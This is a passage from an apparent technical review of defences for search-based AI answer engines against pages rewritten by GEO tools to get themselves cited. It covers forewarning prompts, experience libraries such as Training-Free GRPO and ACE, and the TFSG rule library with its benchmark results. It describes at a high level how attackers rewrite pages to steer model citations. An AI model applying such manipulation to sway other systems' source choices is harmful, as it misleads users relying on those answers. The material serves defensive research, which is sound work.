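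The effect also makes the forewarning results harder to interpret. Every model that received the forewarning had also rated the notice, so the figures measure what a warning adds to a rating. A deployed system that never asks for a rating starts from a higher rate of harmful actions, and the forewarning might have a larger or smaller effect there.

### Better judgement or more caution?

A warning that makes a model act less often will prevent some harm even if the model can't tell genuine notices from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates how readily the model acts from how well it tells the notices apart. It assumes that each notice gives the model some evidence for acting, and that the model acts when the strength of that evidence exceeds a threshold. Genuine notices should give stronger evidence on average, but some false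 notices will give stronger evidence than some genuine ones.

Let *H* be the proportion of genuine notices on which the model acts and *F* the proportion of false ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, *d*′, is the distance between genuine and false notices, and a higher value means better discrimination. The second, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means more caution.

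Kanaan and colleagues do not give these measures for actions, so the values below were calculated for this report from their rounded rates. They compare the rating alone with the rating plus the forewarning. Qwen3-14B is missing because it acted on every genuine notice, which makes *z*(*H*) infinite.

| Model | *H* (%) | *F* (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 89 → 48 | 29 → 7 | 1.78 → 1.43 | −0.34 → 0.76 |
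| Gemma-2-27B | 99 → 92 | 72 → 52 | 1.74 → 1.35 | −1.45 → −0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 78 | 75 → 53 | 1.08 → 0.70 | −1.21 → −0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 → 97 | 83 → 79 | 1.37 → 1.07 | −1.64 → −1.34 |

In Gemini, the forewarning prevented three quarters of the harmful actions but also nearly half of the genuine ones. The model became much more cautious about acting, and its ability to tell harmful actions from genuine ones, if anything, got worse. The other three models changed in the same directions.

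The increase in caution is much more certain than the loss of discrimination. On the rough assumption that the samples are independent, Gemini's fall in *d*′ is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, while its rise in *c* is about ten standard errors. The formulas for *d*′ and *c* assume that evidence follows normal curves with equal spread, which is doubtful here because Gemini refused every notice of one kind and acted on almost half of the other. The difference between *H* and *F* doesn't depend on that assumption. It shrank from 60 to 41 points in Gemini, but grew from 27 to 40 in Gemma-2-27B and slightly in the other two models. The safest reading is that the forewarning made all four models more cautious, and that there is no consistent evidence of better discrimination in what they did.

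Kanaan and colleagues also measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen genuine notice above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The forewarning and both prebunks raised this score in all five models, by 0.02 to 0.20. It rose even in Qwen3-14B, whose actions hardly changed. Better ratings did not reliably lead to better actions, so a study that measured only ratings would have overstated the benefit of all three interventions.

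The wording of the forewarning may partly explain why the model acted on fewer genuine notices. The forewarning included advice to verify claims through an official channel, but none of the model's four tools could do this. A model that followed the advice literally could not act on genuine notices either. Advice to verify is more useful to a model that can run another search, as Bi and colleagues' agents could.

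### When is a warning worth having?

How much a warning helps depends partly on how common attacks are. If one notice in a hundred is false, then at the rates above, the forewarning would prevent about 185 legitimate actions for every harmful one it prevented in Gemini, and about 35 in Gemma-2-27B. An operator might accept that for bank transfers, especially if the model asks the user to confirm instead of refusing, but probably not for calendar entries.

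In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model debated questions of common sense, morality and general knowledge after reading a false passage. A sentence added to the prompt warned the models that extra information might be wrong and told them to check it against their own knowledge. When all three copies had read the passage, this warning improved accuracy significantly in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points when the copies voted on the answer. With a true passage or none, the warning changed accuracy under voting by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was significant. Each task had only 98 to 183 questions, so a real loss of a few points might not have reached significance. Even so, this result is much better than Gemini's loss of 41 points on genuine notices.

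The results probably differ because Becker and colleagues' models could answer many of the questions correctly without a passage, so when warned to distrust the passage, they could rely on general knowledge instead. General knowledge can't settle whether a fictional college has moved an event, so a model has to trust the notice, check it elsewhere or do nothing.

Reasoning before answering also helps. In Bi and colleagues' study, turning on explicit reasoning with the warning in place reduced the fooled rate from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. The warning still had an effect without reasoning, so the two measures complement each other.

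A fixed warning is therefore reasonable as long as it isn't the only defence. It takes a few dozen words and often prevents some harm, but it gives the same advice for every question. A model answering the question about filter jugs may be able to identify the laboratory standard for lead removal, and a general warning might prompt it to look for that standard on the shop's page. The warning would not describe the kinds of evidence that had misled the model on similar questions before.

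## How can past results be turned into written guidance without retraining?

A defender who wants to tell a model which kinds of evidence have misled it needs a record of its past answers and a way to turn that record into advice. The methods come mostly from research on improving models at mathematics, web search and other tasks, with no attacker involved. They produce text rather than new weights, so they work on frozen models.

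### From retrying one task to learning for the next

In an early example, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task, wrote a short note on what went wrong and read the note before trying again. It usually kept only the last one to three notes. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, agents working this way completed 130 of 134 tasks, with up to 12 attempts at each. But each note concerned a single task, and people using a search engine don't keep asking the same question, so lessons are useful there only if they carry over to new questions.

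In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent first practised on training tasks. A model then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for habits common to successes at different tasks, and wrote general rules. It could add or edit a rule, or vote one up or down based on its own opinion rather than a measurement of the rule's effect. Each rule started with a score of two and was removed when its score reached zero. The agent later read the whole list before attempting new tasks, with one try at each.

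Other researchers have developed ways to search for better prompts. OPRO, a method from 2023, gives a model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks it for a better one. DSPy, a programming framework for language-model systems, includes optimisers that try out combinations of instructions and worked examples. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* that such optimisers keep whatever scores best on a set of development questions. The result is a single prompt, whereas an experience library consists of separate rules that a defender can replace or remove one at a time.

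### Replacing a number with an explanation

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), most of them at Tencent, built such a library in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Their method, Training-Free GRPO, copies the structure of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard way of training models by reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In ordinary GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

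$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Suppose five answers to a maths problem receive the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √0.24, or about 0.49. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ 1.22, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ −0.82. Training then makes the first and third answers more likely and the others less likely. If all five answers were right, or all five wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group.

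The figure 1.22 contains no information about what the correct answers did differently. Training-Free GRPO replaces it with a written explanation:

1. The model answers each question five times with the current library in its prompt. The library is empty at the start.
2. A grader scores the answers. If all five have the same score, the method skips the question.
3. The same model summarises each attempt step by step, noting errors and any library rules that the attempt used. It can see the grade and the correct answer.
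4. The model compares the five summaries, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and proposes changes to the library.
5. After a whole batch of questions, the model reviews all the proposals together. It can add, delete or modify rules, or keep the library as it is. The prompt for this step also lets it merge similar rules.

According to the prompt, rules should be at most 32 words long and describe strategy rather than particular calculations, but several of the published rules are longer. One published rule is to check that a solution to a geometry problem lies on the segment, not on its extension.

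Cai and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a problem about two rectangles, for which the model answered 106.9 without the library and 104, the correct answer, with it. The model drew both rectangles on the same side of a line in the first attempt and on opposite sides in the second. Both drawings fit the wording of the problem, and none of the four rules quoted alongside the correct attempt specifies which side to choose, so the example is weak evidence that the library helped. Average results are a better guide to what a rule does than individual successes.

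### Did the comparisons help?

For the main experiment, Cai and colleagues used 100 maths problems and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a frozen model with 671 billion parameters that could run code. They went through the problems three times and updated the library once after each pass, which took six hours in total and cost about $18. They then tested the library on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school contest. The model attempted each problem 32 times. The table compares the full method with reduced versions.

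| Library | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Rules written without any trials | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Learned without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Learned from one answer per question | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Rules that the model wrote from general knowledge made no difference. These rules are the closest counterpart here to a fixed warning. The model wrote as many of them as the full method had learned, so the number of rules doesn't explain the full method's advantage. Learning from one answer per question kept only about a quarter of the improvement on the 2025 problems, and learning without the correct answers kept less than a fifth.

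This is reasonable evidence that comparing attempts is useful, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate that effect. With one answer per question, the model had nothing to compare, but it also had only a fifth as many attempts to learn from. Each year's contest has only 30 problems, so the gain of 5.4 points is between one and two problems.

Cai and colleagues' result beats smaller models whose fine-tuning cost $10,000 or more, mostly because the model they started with already scored 67.9% on the 2025 problems with no library. When they applied the method to Qwen3-32B for about $4, its score rose from 19.5% to 25.4%. Fine-tuning a different model of the same size had raised its score from 23.1% to 49.3%. A library is much cheaper, but on this evidence it changes a model's performance much less. An operator can also leave a maths library out of the prompt when the question isn't about maths,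 whereas the same fine-tuning reduced the other model's web-search score from 31.9% to 18.3%.

The web-search results are closer to the problem of choosing sources. After learning from 100 practice questions, the DeepSeek model correctly answered 67.8% of questions on its first attempt, up from 63.2%. In a smaller comparison, a weaker model, QwQ-32B, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method needs a capable model. This is plausible, but the drop is a single question out of 51, and the number of questions QwQ-32B answered correctly at least once in three attempts rose by one. The library therefore made no detectable difference to the weaker model.

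### What maths problems leave out

Maths problems have correct answers that anyone can check, and nobody changes the problems to exploit the library. A defender has neither advantage. Someone must decide what counts as a successful defence, and avoiding a manipulated page by citing nothing shouldn't count. The defender also has to know which practice pages were manipulated. Results were weak without correct answers, which suggests that a model can't easily make up for missing labels by comparing its own attempts.

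Comparing results across different questions may also make it harder to tell why a defence succeeded or failed. When a model answers one question five times, the difference between success and failure must come from the attempts. Training-Free Shield Generation, which Li and colleagues based on this idea, instead compares successful and failed defences across different questions, so the pages and the difficulty vary too.

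Rules that help with honest sources can be wrong for dishonest ones. Cai and colleagues' model learned a library of rules for web search, including one to prefer official primary sources to secondary coverage. That rule helped with a question about the rewards in an online game. Without the library, the model relied on search snippets and left half the question unanswered, but with it, the model opened the company's own announcement and found the figure. However, the maker of a filter jug is a good source for its price and a poor one for whether it removes lead. Learning only from harmless questions would give no reason to add that distinction to the library.

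### How rewriting loses detail

Someone also has to keep the library up to date. If a model rewrites all its notes after every step, it can lose most of them and become less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and gives an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that works this way. The method was tested on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

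They also describe a slower version, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation favours short, generic instructions. In earlier work on software testing, the process kept producing near-identical versions of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". A defence library that shrank in this way would become little more than a fixed warning.

The ACE system stores each rule as a separate entry with an identifier and counts of how often the model found it helpful or harmful. The model writes only the new rule, and ordinary code inserts it and removes near-duplicates. ACE completed 76.2% of AppWorld's standard test tasks with these separate updates and 67.3% without them.

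Written guidance can also grow too long if rules are never removed. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed a version of ACE that could only add rules through 1,000 steps on FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps. By the end, the library had 919 rules and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy was 6.85%. At least nine in ten of the final responses had no readable answer or didn't return the four labels the task required, apparently because the accumulated rules had obscured the basic instructions.

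Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the updating process more closely in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 grid puzzles that it could already solve and had it revise its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of those puzzles with the notes in its prompt. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, because its score could only fall. But accuracy also fell in ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles, from an average of 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

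The researchers then restricted what the model could do at each update:

| What happens at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing notes | 43.2 |
| It only adds notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| It adds and deletes notes but doesn't edit them | 64.0 |
| It only adds notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| It writes no notes and keeps the raw records | 76.6 |

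Mistakes in old notes seem to have shaped the new ones, and this may have done at least as much harm as rewriting, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the most damaging single step. Preventing rewriting gained only 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes as well gained another 20. Prompt length was probably not the main cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by fewer than four points.

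Rewriting a lesson loses details, including the conditions under which it applies. For example, a rule to distrust a shop's claims about lead removal unless an independent test supports them could become a rule to distrust shops. The model would then reject shops' accurate pages about prices and replacement cartridges.

Keeping only raw records would be awkward for a defender because records of failed defences include the manipulated pages, which take up space and might mislead the model again. A reasonable compromise is to store the records outside the prompt and occasionally write a new library from all of them at once.

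### Does a given library help?

The same procedure can produce both helpful and harmful libraries. Pham and colleagues ran ACE three times on the same AppWorld tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the order of the tasks and the random choices in the model's answers. The model scored 78.4 with no library and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three libraries. With less detailed feedback during learning, all three libraries lowered the score, the worst by 69.6 points. Cai and colleagues report one score for each version of their method, so it is unclear how much their results would vary if they learned the library again.

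The model that wrote the rules was bad at identifying the harmful ones. One rule required it to give a non-empty answer when closing a task. Many AppWorld tasks need no answer, and with this and similar rules in the prompt, the model wrongly gave one in 69.0% of those tasks, up from 37.5%. Yet the model had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had evidence that it had followed the rule but not of how the task would have gone without it, and ExpeL's votes have the same weakness.

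Pham and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the rules directly. They sorted each library into eight groups of related rules and included each group at random in half of the practice attempts. The estimated effect of group *j* is

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 0]$$

where *y* is the score on a task and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the group was in the prompt and 0 if it was not. If attempts with a group average 0.62 and attempts without it average 0.70, the effect is −0.08 and the group should go. Because the other groups also vary at random, one set of attempts is enough to measure all eight. The researchers kept the groups with positive effects, and then used fresh practice tasks to choose between the trimmed libraries, the complete ones and no library.

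Across 19 combinations of memory system, model and test, this raised the average score to 66.9, compared with 54.1 for no library and 55.5 for an untested one. Letting the model judge which rules to remove gave 53.8. But testing three complete libraries and using the best one, or none if all three did harm, reached 66.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing before use, which a defender can do with no statistics beyond an average.

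Both such a test and the learning itself depend on reliable feedback. When ACE learned during use on FiNER, it raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers and lowered it to 67.3% without them. The practice tasks also have to resemble the real ones. For a defence, they would need to include manipulated pages, good pages that look similar and ordinary questions with no attack.

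## How is a library of guidance on source use built and applied?

Training-Free Shield Generation (TFSG) learns from cases of roughly this kind. Li and colleagues developed it as half of GEO Defender, a defence against malicious GEO. The other half, Shield Reranker, is a small model trained to rank rewritten pages lower. Some of these pages still reach the prompt, so TFSG gives the frozen target model a library of rules for dealing with them. An operator can use either half alone.

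Each practice case, like the study's test cases, has ten search results, one of which is a rewritten page. The other nine are good pages for comparison. None of the practice cases is an ordinary question with no attack, although the model receives something close to one whenever the reranker leaves the rewritten page out of the five it passes on.

### What a rule contains

A TFSG rule is a form with a dozen fields:

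| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A label such as R7, which lets a model say which rule it used |
| Type | Attack pattern, false-positive guard, decision boundary or coverage policy |
| Description | The principle, in plain language |
| Trigger signals | Visible features of a page that call for caution |
| Benign counter-signals | Visible features that should protect a good page |
| Apply when, avoid when | The conditions under which the rule does and doesn't hold (two fields) |
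| Action | Keep, keep as fallback, or filter |
| Strength | Weak, medium or strong |
| Guards to check | Identifiers of false-positive guards that the model must also consult |
| Evidence | The practice cases behind the rule |
| Status | Whether the rule is active |

The signals have to be visible in the page text because the model has little other information about the sources. Its prompt contains the text of each page, a number, and an instruction not to use outside knowledge, but no separate field for the web address or publisher. A rule can favour an independent test over a shop only if the text distinguishes them. An operator whose prompts include web addresses could also learn rules about publishers.

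There are four types of rule. The examples in this table are invented:

| Type | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack pattern | Recognise manipulation | Be wary of a page that answers every part of the question with the same product. |
| False-positive guard | Protect good pages that resemble attacks | A clear summary at the top is no reason to distrust a page. |
| Decision boundary | Settle ambiguous cases | If a page makes confident claims without support, use it only as a fallback. |
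| Coverage policy | Keep enough evidence for a full answer | Before rejecting a page, check that another one covers the same point. |

Guards and coverage policies are there to prevent over-defence, which a typical fixed warning doesn't address.

According to Li and colleagues, each entry also holds statistics on its outcomes, which the system updates after every case where the model used the rule. However, their list of fields does not include these statistics, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to add a field for them.

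### Trusting a page is separate from citing it

A rule's action is one of three decisions about a page. "Keep" means the model can use the page as normal evidence. "Keep as fallback", which the prompts call `suspicious_keep`, means the model should cite the page only if it can't support the answer otherwise. "Filter" means the model should neither use nor cite the page. A filtered page stays in the prompt, so the model has read it and must disregard it.

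The model makes this decision separately from choosing what to cite. A reliable page that the answer doesn't need is still a "keep", and Li and colleagues tell the model not to downgrade such a page for going uncited. They explain that a document's reliability is separate from the answer's coverage.

The distinction affects what the system learns. Suppose three good pages confirm that a filter jug removes lead and the answer cites two of them. If the system treated the third as rejected, it would record over-defence that had not occurred and might weaken a useful rule. Separate decisions can also reveal near misses, in which the model trusted a rewritten page but happened not to cite it.

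The fallback option counts against the defence in Li and colleagues' tests, which treat any citation of the rewritten page as a successful attack. The option also applies to the whole page, so the model has to give a jug maker's page a single label even if the price seems reliable and the claim about lead seems doubtful. Limiting a rule to questions about performance helps, unless the user asks about price and performance together.

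### Starting from worked contrasts

Li and colleagues made 36 practice cases by having three GEO tools (AutoGEO, AgenticGEO and MAGEO) each rewrite one page for each of 12 questions. Wu and colleagues found that AutoGEO's learned rules for shopping questions included giving step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations. MAGEO comes from *From Experience to Skill* by Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026).

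MAGEO also keeps an experience library, so attackers can learn from experience in much the same way as defenders. One language-model agent analyses an answer engine's preferences, and others plan the changes, edit the page and reject versions that stray from the original meaning. After a successful session, MAGEO stores the edits that repeatedly worked, the engine and type of question they suit, and the gain they produced.

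TFSG's library starts empty. With no rules to misapply, the model would probably reject few good pages, so ordinary trials would teach the system a lot about missed attacks and little about over-defence. Li and colleagues therefore use six of the 36 cases as controlled contrasts, which their prompt describes as manually constructed. For each question among them, the contrasts show three kinds of outcome:

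- The model correctly filters the rewritten page.
- The model wrongly filters good pages.
- The model keeps everything.

A language model called the Analyzer reads these contrasts and writes the first rules, ten at most. It first compares the rewritten pages with the good pages that were wrongly filtered, to work out which visible differences justify filtering and which similarities are superficial. The version that keeps everything serves only as a control. Li and colleagues warn the Analyzer not to make keeping pages the default, because such a library would stop no attacks, even though it would never reject a good page.

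The prompts include no instruction for the Analyzer to compare a rewritten page with its original, although the researchers have both and use such pairs to train Shield Reranker. That comparison would show exactly what the GEO tool had changed. Comparing the page with other pages mixes the effects of rewriting with differences in subject, publisher and quality.

### From answers to labelled outcomes

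The other 30 cases revise the library in three batches of ten. For each case *i*, Shield Reranker selects five pages, *D*ᵢ, and the target model *F* answers the question *q*ᵢ with the current library ℰₜ in its prompt:

$$(y_i, z_i) = F(q_i, D_i, \mathcal{E}_t)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the answer and *z*ᵢ is a trace, meaning a record of how the model says it treated each page. Only afterwards does the system consult the hidden label that identifies the rewritten page. It then sorts the case as follows:

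- In a success, the answer avoids the rewritten page's influence and keeps enough good evidence.
- In a missed attack, the rewritten page still influences the answer.
- In over-defence, the model rejects good evidence that it should have used.

A case can be both a missed attack and over-defence if the model rejects good pages and relies on the rewritten one. Li and colleagues give no threshold for "enough" good evidence. The traces include the model's own assessment of whether its evidence was sufficient, but that assessment may be unreliable when the model has just rejected too many pages.

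If the target model saw the labels before answering, it could avoid the labelled page, and the case would not test the rules. The Analyzer does see the outcomes, so it could write rules that don't help with new questions. One version of its prompt therefore bans rules that depend on labels, page numbers, search ranks, the names of GEO tools or the specific people and things in a question.

The label records only that one of the three tools rewrote the page. If the tool rewrote a health service's page, a model that sensibly relied on that page would be recorded as having missed an attack. The other nine pages count as good because the researchers' tools did not rewrite them, but their owners may have optimised them too. The library therefore ends up with guidance for recognising the effects of certain rewriting tools, which overlap only partly with the signs of an untrustworthy source.

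The batches probably contain few missed attacks. In Li and colleagues' later tests, the ordinary reranker let 56% of rewritten pages into the final five, which would be five or six in a batch of ten. Shield Reranker should let through fewer, especially in these batches, because it was trained on the same set of practice cases. Li and colleagues don't report how many cases succeeded and how many failed, so some rules may rest on only one or two failures.

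They call each round of revision an epoch, which usually means a full pass through the training data. The system uses each case only once, without the repeated attempts used in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The three versions of each question also can't all stay together in batches of ten, so at least one question must have its versions split between batches. Some of the apparent progress between batches could therefore come from seeing the same question again.

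Building a library this way takes only about 34 model calls if people write the contrasts by hand: one to write the first rules, 30 to answer the practice questions and three to revise the library.

### Models with and without visible reasoning

The Analyzer needs information on which rules the model applied and why it trusted each page. Li and colleagues obtain this in two ways.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM-5.2 fill in a structured form along with their answer. For every page, the form records the model's decision, its confidence in that decision, the rules it used, the passages that mattered, a short reason and whether the page contributed to the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returns its reasoning as separate text, so it only has to write the answer, and the system stores the reasoning with the answer.

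Li and colleagues warn that neither kind of trace faithfully describes the computation that produced the answer. The structured form gives a specific reason for concern because it puts the answer before the decisions about pages. Models generate text in order, so a model has already cited or ignored a page by the time it generates the explanation. The explanation may be a justification after the fact, and it may list a rule that made no difference. The outcome statistics have the same weakness, because the system updates them for the rules the model lists as used.

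Each approach has a further drawback. With the structured form, the practice task differs from the real one, in which the model returns only an answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro practises with the same prompt it will use later, but the system sorts its cases only by whether the answer cited the rewritten page, so an answer that avoided the page by citing hardly anything would count as a success. The Analyzer's prompt includes an instruction to protect good sources, but no separate group of over-defence cases to learn from.

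### Proposing and checking changes

After each batch, the Analyzer *A* compares the successes *S*ₜ with the failures *U*ₜ and proposes a set of changes to the library:

$$\Delta\mathcal{E}_t = A(\mathcal{E}_t, S_t, U_t), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}_t \oplus \Delta\mathcal{E}_t$$

The symbol ⊕ means the system applies the changes to individual entries. The Analyzer can add an ordinary rule or a false-positive guard, modify or delete a rule, merge several rules, or leave a rule unchanged. Each proposal includes a reason and supporting cases.

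When an attack is missed, the Analyzer checks whether an attack pattern failed to trigger or a guard wrongly protected the rewritten page. If the same guard repeatedly makes this error, the Analyzer should narrow the conditions under which it applies. When the defence removes a good page, the Analyzer identifies the rule responsible and the reassuring signals that the model ignored. It can then weaken the rule, add a guard or change the action from filtering to fallback. Li and colleagues prefer repairing rules to deleting them, and refining existing boundaries to adding many narrow rules.

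The Analyzer is not allowed to rewrite the whole library at once, which should prevent the sudden collapse seen in Dynamic Cheatsheet. It can still lose details when it modifies or merges rules, and it works with the old rules in view. Both were associated with lower accuracy in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

Ordinary code called the Controller then checks that each proposal has valid identifiers, the required fields and an allowed action, and updates the library. It doesn't assess what a rule means, so a rule to filter every page containing a percentage would pass if the Analyzer had filled in the form correctly.

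This division of labour protects the library from badly formatted output, and a human reviewer can check the reasons and case references. But Li and colleagues don't describe testing whether a revision helps before the system adopts it. The next batch provides some feedback, but on different cases. Someone rebuilding TFSG could add a test like Pham and colleagues' by setting aside a few practice questions, running them with the old and new libraries, and keeping the library that performs better.

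### An invented rule and its revision

Li and colleagues' paper includes the full prompts but no learned rules, so the following rule, R7, and its cases are invented.

In one practice case, the question is which filter jugs remove lead from tap water. A GEO tool has rewritten a shop's page to open with a recommendation, follow it with a step-by-step buying guide, and give the jug's claimed removal rate as a precise percentage, with no indication of who measured it. The target model cites the page for its main claim, and its trace records a "keep" decision because the page is specific and gives a clear recommendation. The case is labelled a missed attack, and the Analyzer adds R7 to the library.

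In the next batch, a user asks which bicycle helmets protect best in a crash. One of the five pages comes from a university laboratory. It opens with the highest-rated helmet and contains dozens of percentages, but it also explains the test and lists helmets that did badly. The model filters this page, cites R7 as the reason and answers from two vague magazine articles. No GEO tool has touched the laboratory's page, so this is over-defence, and the Analyzer narrows the rule:

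| Field | R7 after the missed attack | R7 after the over-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Attack pattern | Attack pattern |
| Description | Reject pages that combine a direct recommendation with many figures. | Don't base a claim about performance on unexplained figures from a page that promotes one product. |
| Trigger signals | Opens with a recommendation; gives several percentages | Recommends one product throughout; gives percentages without naming a test |
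| Benign counter-signals | Recommends no product | Names the tester and the method; reports poor results too |
| Apply when | The question asks which product to choose | The question asks how well a product works |
| Avoid when | No other page answers the question | The figures have a named source, or the answer needs only a price or size |
| Action | Filter | Keep as fallback |
| Strength | Medium | Medium |
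| Guards to check | None | R8 |

The Analyzer also adds R8 to guard against false positives, under which a large number of statistics is not in itself a sign of manipulation. The Controller accepts both changes because R7 already exists, R8 is a new identifier and the forms are complete. It had accepted the first version of R7 for similar reasons.

With the new version of R7, the target model should reject fewer good pages, but the rule is also easier to evade. A shop could name a test that never took place, and the model, which can't look it up, might count the name in the page's favour. Further practice could make the rule more precise, but it can't supply information that is missing from the pages.

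### Answering a new question

The library no longer changes after the third batch. When a user asks a new question, Shield Reranker selects five pages, and the system puts the question, the pages and all active rules into one prompt. The target model then answers in a single call, without using labels, the Analyzer or the Controller.

Suppose a user asks whether air purifiers remove formaldehyde, and the library contains the narrowed R7. A manufacturer recommends its own purifier throughout its page and claims a 98% reduction without naming a test. A consumer magazine describes its test method and lists two purifiers that failed. R7 applies to the manufacturer's page, so the model should treat that page as a fallback. The magazine's page also has many figures, but its named method and unfavourable results count in its favour, and under R8 the model should not hold the figures against it.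 The model should therefore base its answer on the magazine's test. If the user had also asked the price of replacement filters, and only the manufacturer gave one, the model could still cite the manufacturer's page for that.

This is how the rule is meant to work, but the operator wouldn't see these steps. The model returns only the answer and its citations, without a decision for each page or a list of rules used. To audit the system, an operator could ask for the structured form from the construction stage. This would make the output longer, and the warning about faithfulness would apply to that output too.

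The final prompt also leaves out the field that links a rule to its guards. R8 is still in the library, but R7 no longer includes an instruction to check it. Someone rebuilding the system could easily restore the link.

TFSG gives the model every active rule for every question. MAGEO instead retrieves only the skills that match the answer engine and the type of question, and removes old or little-used ones when a category becomes too large. Including every rule avoids the risk of failing to retrieve the right one, and is manageable with a small library. However, Li and colleagues set a limit only for the first ten rules and don't state the length of the final libraries, so it is unclear how much text they add to each prompt. Ten rules as long as the narrowed R7 would add somewhat less than 1,000 words.

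Li and colleagues also don't say which model served as the Analyzer. Anyone repeating the work would have to choose one, and the quality of the rules may depend heavily on that choice. The rules also depend on the target model, because its answers and mistakes supply the cases. They built a separate library for each of their five target models.

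## How well does learned guidance on sources work?

The published results for TFSG so far come from its developers, Li and colleagues, who tested the libraries on questions they had not used to build them. With the full GEO Defender system, the five target models cited the rewritten page in 6.20% of cases on average, compared with 50.32% with no defence. The trained reranker accounts for much of that drop, so the figure is a poor measure of what the written rules achieve alone. A smaller comparison on GPT-5.5 separates the effect of the rules from that of the reranker.

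### The test set

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, GEO-DefenseBench, from 100 questions sampled from the set that Aggarwal and colleagues published with *GEO*. They used 12 of the questions for the 36 practice cases. For each of the other 88, seven GEO tools rewrote the same search result, and each version replaced the original in a separate test case alongside the same nine good pages, giving 616 test cases. No question or original page appears in both the practice and test cases.

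The researchers used the three tools from the practice cases and four that were new to the defence: the rewriting methods from *GEO*; GEO-SFE, which changes a page's structure; IF-GEO, which combines edits aimed at several questions; and RAID-GSEO, which rewrites a page to suit what different kinds of user want.

Li and colleagues compared GEO Defender with the perplexity filter and with the Static Safety Prompt, a fixed warning of about 60 words. The prompt instructs the model to consider whether a result's wording or presentation seems designed to manipulate source selection, and to prefer claims that other results support. It also warns against relying on a suspicious page alone or citing a page just because it is more polished or comprehensive. Each cell in the table gives ASR, then BER, both in per cent.

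| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Static Safety Prompt | GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.45 / 89.66 | 43.67 / 87.44 | 36.36 / 71.67 | 5.03 / 86.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.92 / 88.75 | 53.08 / 88.03 | 48.38 / 87.91 | 5.52 / 105.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.35 / 86.16 | 48.86 / 86.12 | 49.03 / 84.78 | 5.19 / 87.19 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.76 / 86.46 | 52.44 / 87.21 | 50.32 / 84.39 | 7.47 / 87.64 |
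| GLM-5.2 | 51.14 / 87.96 | 52.11 / 89.91 | 50.81 / 87.80 | 7.79 / 103.84 |
| Average | 50.32 / 87.80 | 50.03 / 87.74 | 46.98 / 83.31 | 6.20 / 94.12 |

The perplexity filter moved a page down the ranking if its text was less predictable to GPT-2, an old and small language model, than 99% of the good practice pages. It had almost no effect, reducing the number of rewritten pages among the final five from 345 to 341.

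The fixed prompt was nearly as weak on most models. It made models, mainly GPT-5.5, cite fewer sources of every kind. GPT-5.5 accounts for 80% of the total loss in BER across the five models. The warning barely changed either figure on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

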